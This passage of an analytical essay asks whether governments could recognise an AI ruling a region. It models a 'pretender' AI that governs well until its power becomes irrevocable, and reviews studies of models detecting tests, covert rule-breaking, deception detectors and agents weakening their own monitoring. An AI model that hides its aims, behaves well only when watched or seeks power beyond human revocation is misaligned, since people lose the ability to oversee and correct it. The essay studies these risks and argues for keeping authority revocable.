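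A sponsor could still recognise the AI as the region's government, but other states might not follow, as happened when Israel recognised Somaliland. A great power would be a more useful sponsor, since it could veto Security Council measures against the AI and might persuade some allies to recognise it too. The AI would then depend on one sponsor, roughly as South Ossetia does. If that sponsor also supplied the AI's chips and electricity, it might be unclear which of them governed the region.

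### What ten clean years would prove

Governments that got past the legal objections would still have to judge whether the AI could be trusted with more power. Suppose a foreign government thinks the AI is equally likely to be a good ruler or a bad one. A good ruler lapses in 1 per cent of years, say by jailing a critic, and a bad one in 50 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without a lapse is about 0.904 for a good ruler (0.99¹⁰) and about 0.001 for a bad one (0.5¹⁰). After ten clean years, the probability that the AI is good is therefore about 99.9 per cent (0.904 divided by the sum of 0.904 and 0.001).

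The result changes if the bad ruler is a pretender, who intends to abuse power eventually but never lapses while anyone can still take it away. A pretender is certain to have ten clean years, so the probability of good faith becomes 0.904 divided by 1.904, or about 47 per cent. The record that seemed conclusive leaves the government slightly less confident than when it began, because an honest ruler is more likely than a pretender to slip. A hundred clean years would lower the figure to about 27 per cent.

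The answer depends largely on how likely the government thought a pretender was at the start. If it had initially put the chances at 50 per cent for a good ruler, 49 per cent for an openly bad one and 1 per cent for a pretender, then after ten clean years it would put the chance that the AI was ruling in good faith at about 98 per cent. Two governments with different initial estimates could therefore agree on everything the AI had done and still disagree about recognising it.

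Human politicians pretend too, and other states recognise them, but a human pretender has to keep the secret from colleagues and family and has only a few decades to benefit from it. With an AI, nobody has a good basis for an initial estimate of how likely it is to be pretending. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

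### Models that notice tests

An AI should be easier to examine than a politician in one respect, because its developers can put it in thousands of invented situations, including some where nobody seems to be watching, and observe what it does. This works only if the AI cannot tell an invented situation from a real one.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper, Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

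A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published an experiment in training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. After the training, the rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks the situation is real.

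The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The same month, Anthropic reported that Apollo had seen so much of this awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought more tests of the same kind would reveal little about the model's real aims. This awareness does not prove that the models are pretending, since an honest model would also behave well in a test and might remark that an artificial scenario looked artificial.

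An AI governing a region would know, without needing clues, that foreign governments were watching and what they could still withhold, as Iraq's ministers did in 1931. This creates a commitment problem, because the AI could govern well until it was recognised and then stop. The most informative test would be to convince the AI that it had already won permanent power, but research on test awareness suggests that a capable system might not believe it.

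Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, offers evidence that an AI that is only pretending might find harder to control. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising artificial scenarios, and the model then misbehaved more in some tests. In another 2025 study, Apollo's researchers trained simple detectors on the internal activity of an open Meta model. The detectors caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers when set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

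If a check that good worked on the pretender, passing it would raise the probability of good faith from 47 per cent to about 95 per cent. Ten minutes of inspection would then provide more evidence than another century of good government. But the detectors worked on a model that researchers had prompted or trained to deceive, in settings where the researchers knew the right answer, and Apollo did not consider them reliable enough for a robust defence. A far more capable system might also learn to defeat them, and in some recent cases AI agents have weakened their own monitoring. If a pretender could fool the check half the time, passing it would raise the probability of good faith to only about 64 per cent.

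### What governments stand to lose

Even a government that trusted the AI might not want to recognise it, because recognition would limit what other states could lawfully do if the AI later became dangerous. Foreign troops may normally enter a country with its government's consent, so a lawful human government in the region could invite them in to shut the AI down. Once other states had recognised the AI as the government, the AI would decide whether to consent, and destroying its data centres could count as an attack on a state.

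Recognition would also be hard to undo. Under the Montevideo Convention it is irrevocable, and although Serbia has got some states to withdraw their recognition of Kosovo, Kosovo's government remains in place. A delay in correcting a mistake matters more with an AI ruler, which doesn't age and might use the time to copy itself elsewhere.

The fear of setting a precedent, which made some states reluctant to recognise Kosovo, would be stronger with an AI. Few places have Kosovo's history, but the same software could run in any country with enough computers, and another AI could take over a weak province to start its own ten-year record of governing. Governments would also worry about rivals. If an American company's system governed a region, China would see the region as an American outpost, however independent the system was.

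Self-interest gives most states reasons to refuse, but it could lead some to recognise the AI. Great powers have often recognised new states to help friends or weaken enemies. A government that expected the AI to supply it with cheap electricity or military bases might recognise it quickly, before a rival did.

Governments' public statements and laws suggest they would refuse, although none deals with recognising an AI. In October 2023 China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

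On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior members of parliament, that nations must agree on the core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants in an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future.

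*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham quotes the AI Security Institute's view that companies are already using AI to build their next models, and that how far this will go is "highly uncertain". Burnham was talking about companies losing control of their systems, not foreign policy. But a government that promised humans would always keep control of AI could hardly establish diplomatic relations with an AI that no human controlled.

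### Authority that can be withdrawn

Much of the case against recognising an AI is that recognition would be permanent. The region could instead elect a small assembly, which would let the AI manage fuel and medicine for two years. If that went well, the assembly could renew the arrangement and add the roads, but keep the police, courts and elections under human control. In the terms of earned sovereignty, the AI's authority would be shared, phased, conditional and constrained. The arrangement would omit the determination of final status, which Hooper and Williams treated as a core element of earned sovereignty.

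This arrangement would remove most of the legal difficulty. The assembly would be the region's government, and other states could recognise it or not on the usual grounds. The AI would act on the assembly's behalf. Chesterman calls this functional recognition, under which a system may act for humans but never in its own name. Fears about precedent and rivals would also shrink, since governments already buy software from foreign companies and cancel those contracts.

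It would also change the calculation about pretenders, which behave well in order to reach the point where nobody can remove them. If that point never comes, a pretender must either go on behaving well, in which case residents get good government anyway, or misbehave while people can still stop it. The assembly could renew the AI's control of fuel without being 99.9 per cent sure of its motives, as long as the assembly knew it could survive being wrong for two years.

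All of this assumes that the assembly could take the authority back in practice. If it could not, Pettit's objection about domination would stand. After ten years the assembly might have the legal power to dismiss the AI but nobody left who could run the grid. An expiry date would help, because power would return to people unless they extended the AI's term. Regular periods in which human staff ran each service without the AI would also help, even if they ran it worse.

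Residents would also need good information. Quinn reports that under Delaware's draft, the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that AI-managed companies submit to regulators. Trade secrets may justify some of this secrecy for a shop, but a trial that the public can't examine would do little to earn public trust. Such an exemption would be very hard to defend for an AI that ran a region's hospitals.

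Anthropic takes a similar position on power in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. But it calls granting AIs irrevocable forms of high-stakes power "a substantially further step", thinks such decisions need extreme caution, and wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. It also asks Claude to refuse power it should not have and to cooperate with arrangements for overseeing and revoking power.

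An AI that followed this constitution would never make the imagined AI's claim. It might keep the hospitals supplied in an emergency, but it would hand over control when a legitimate authority asked. The constitution is a company's statement of what it hopes its product will do, so a foreign government could not rely on it to predict how a particular system would behave after ten years in charge. It does show that a leading developer distinguishes between giving AI wider autonomy, which it expects to do, and giving it permanent power, which it would rather not do.

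### The cost of refusing for ever

Permanent refusal might make an AI more dangerous. If good conduct could never improve its position, an AI that wanted more authority would have less reason to behave well and more reason to take what it wanted, or to hide its aims until it could. Williams and two colleagues made the same argument about secessionists in 2015, warning that governments that reward only force teach other movements to fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein similarly argue that AI systems would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them if they could own property, make contracts and sue for damage.

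This argument supports rewarding the AI, but the reward need not be sovereignty. Salib and Goldstein's proposal concerns ordinary private rights, and the assembly could offer the AI renewal, a wider role or a say in how people used it. The argument also does not help to identify a good ruler. It applies most strongly to an AI that behaves well only because it expects something in return, which is the kind that should worry a government most. If such an AI were promised irrevocable power at the end, it could pretend to be a good ruler until that date and then stop.

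Laws with no provision for review have a related weakness. The Regulatory Review's essay points out that a ban on AI personhood is worded the same way whether it is right or wrong about today's systems, and in neither case allows for correction. It suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding should trigger a review. Under either rule, states could refuse recognition now without committing to refuse it to every future system.

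Endless probation would be unjust to a people with a right to govern itself, which is why the UN rejected lack of preparedness as an excuse for keeping colonies, but an AI has no such right. If a future AI were conscious, it might have a strong claim to protection from cruelty or arbitrary deletion. But every human adult has that kind of moral standing, and it does not give any of them the right to rule a region without its people's consent.
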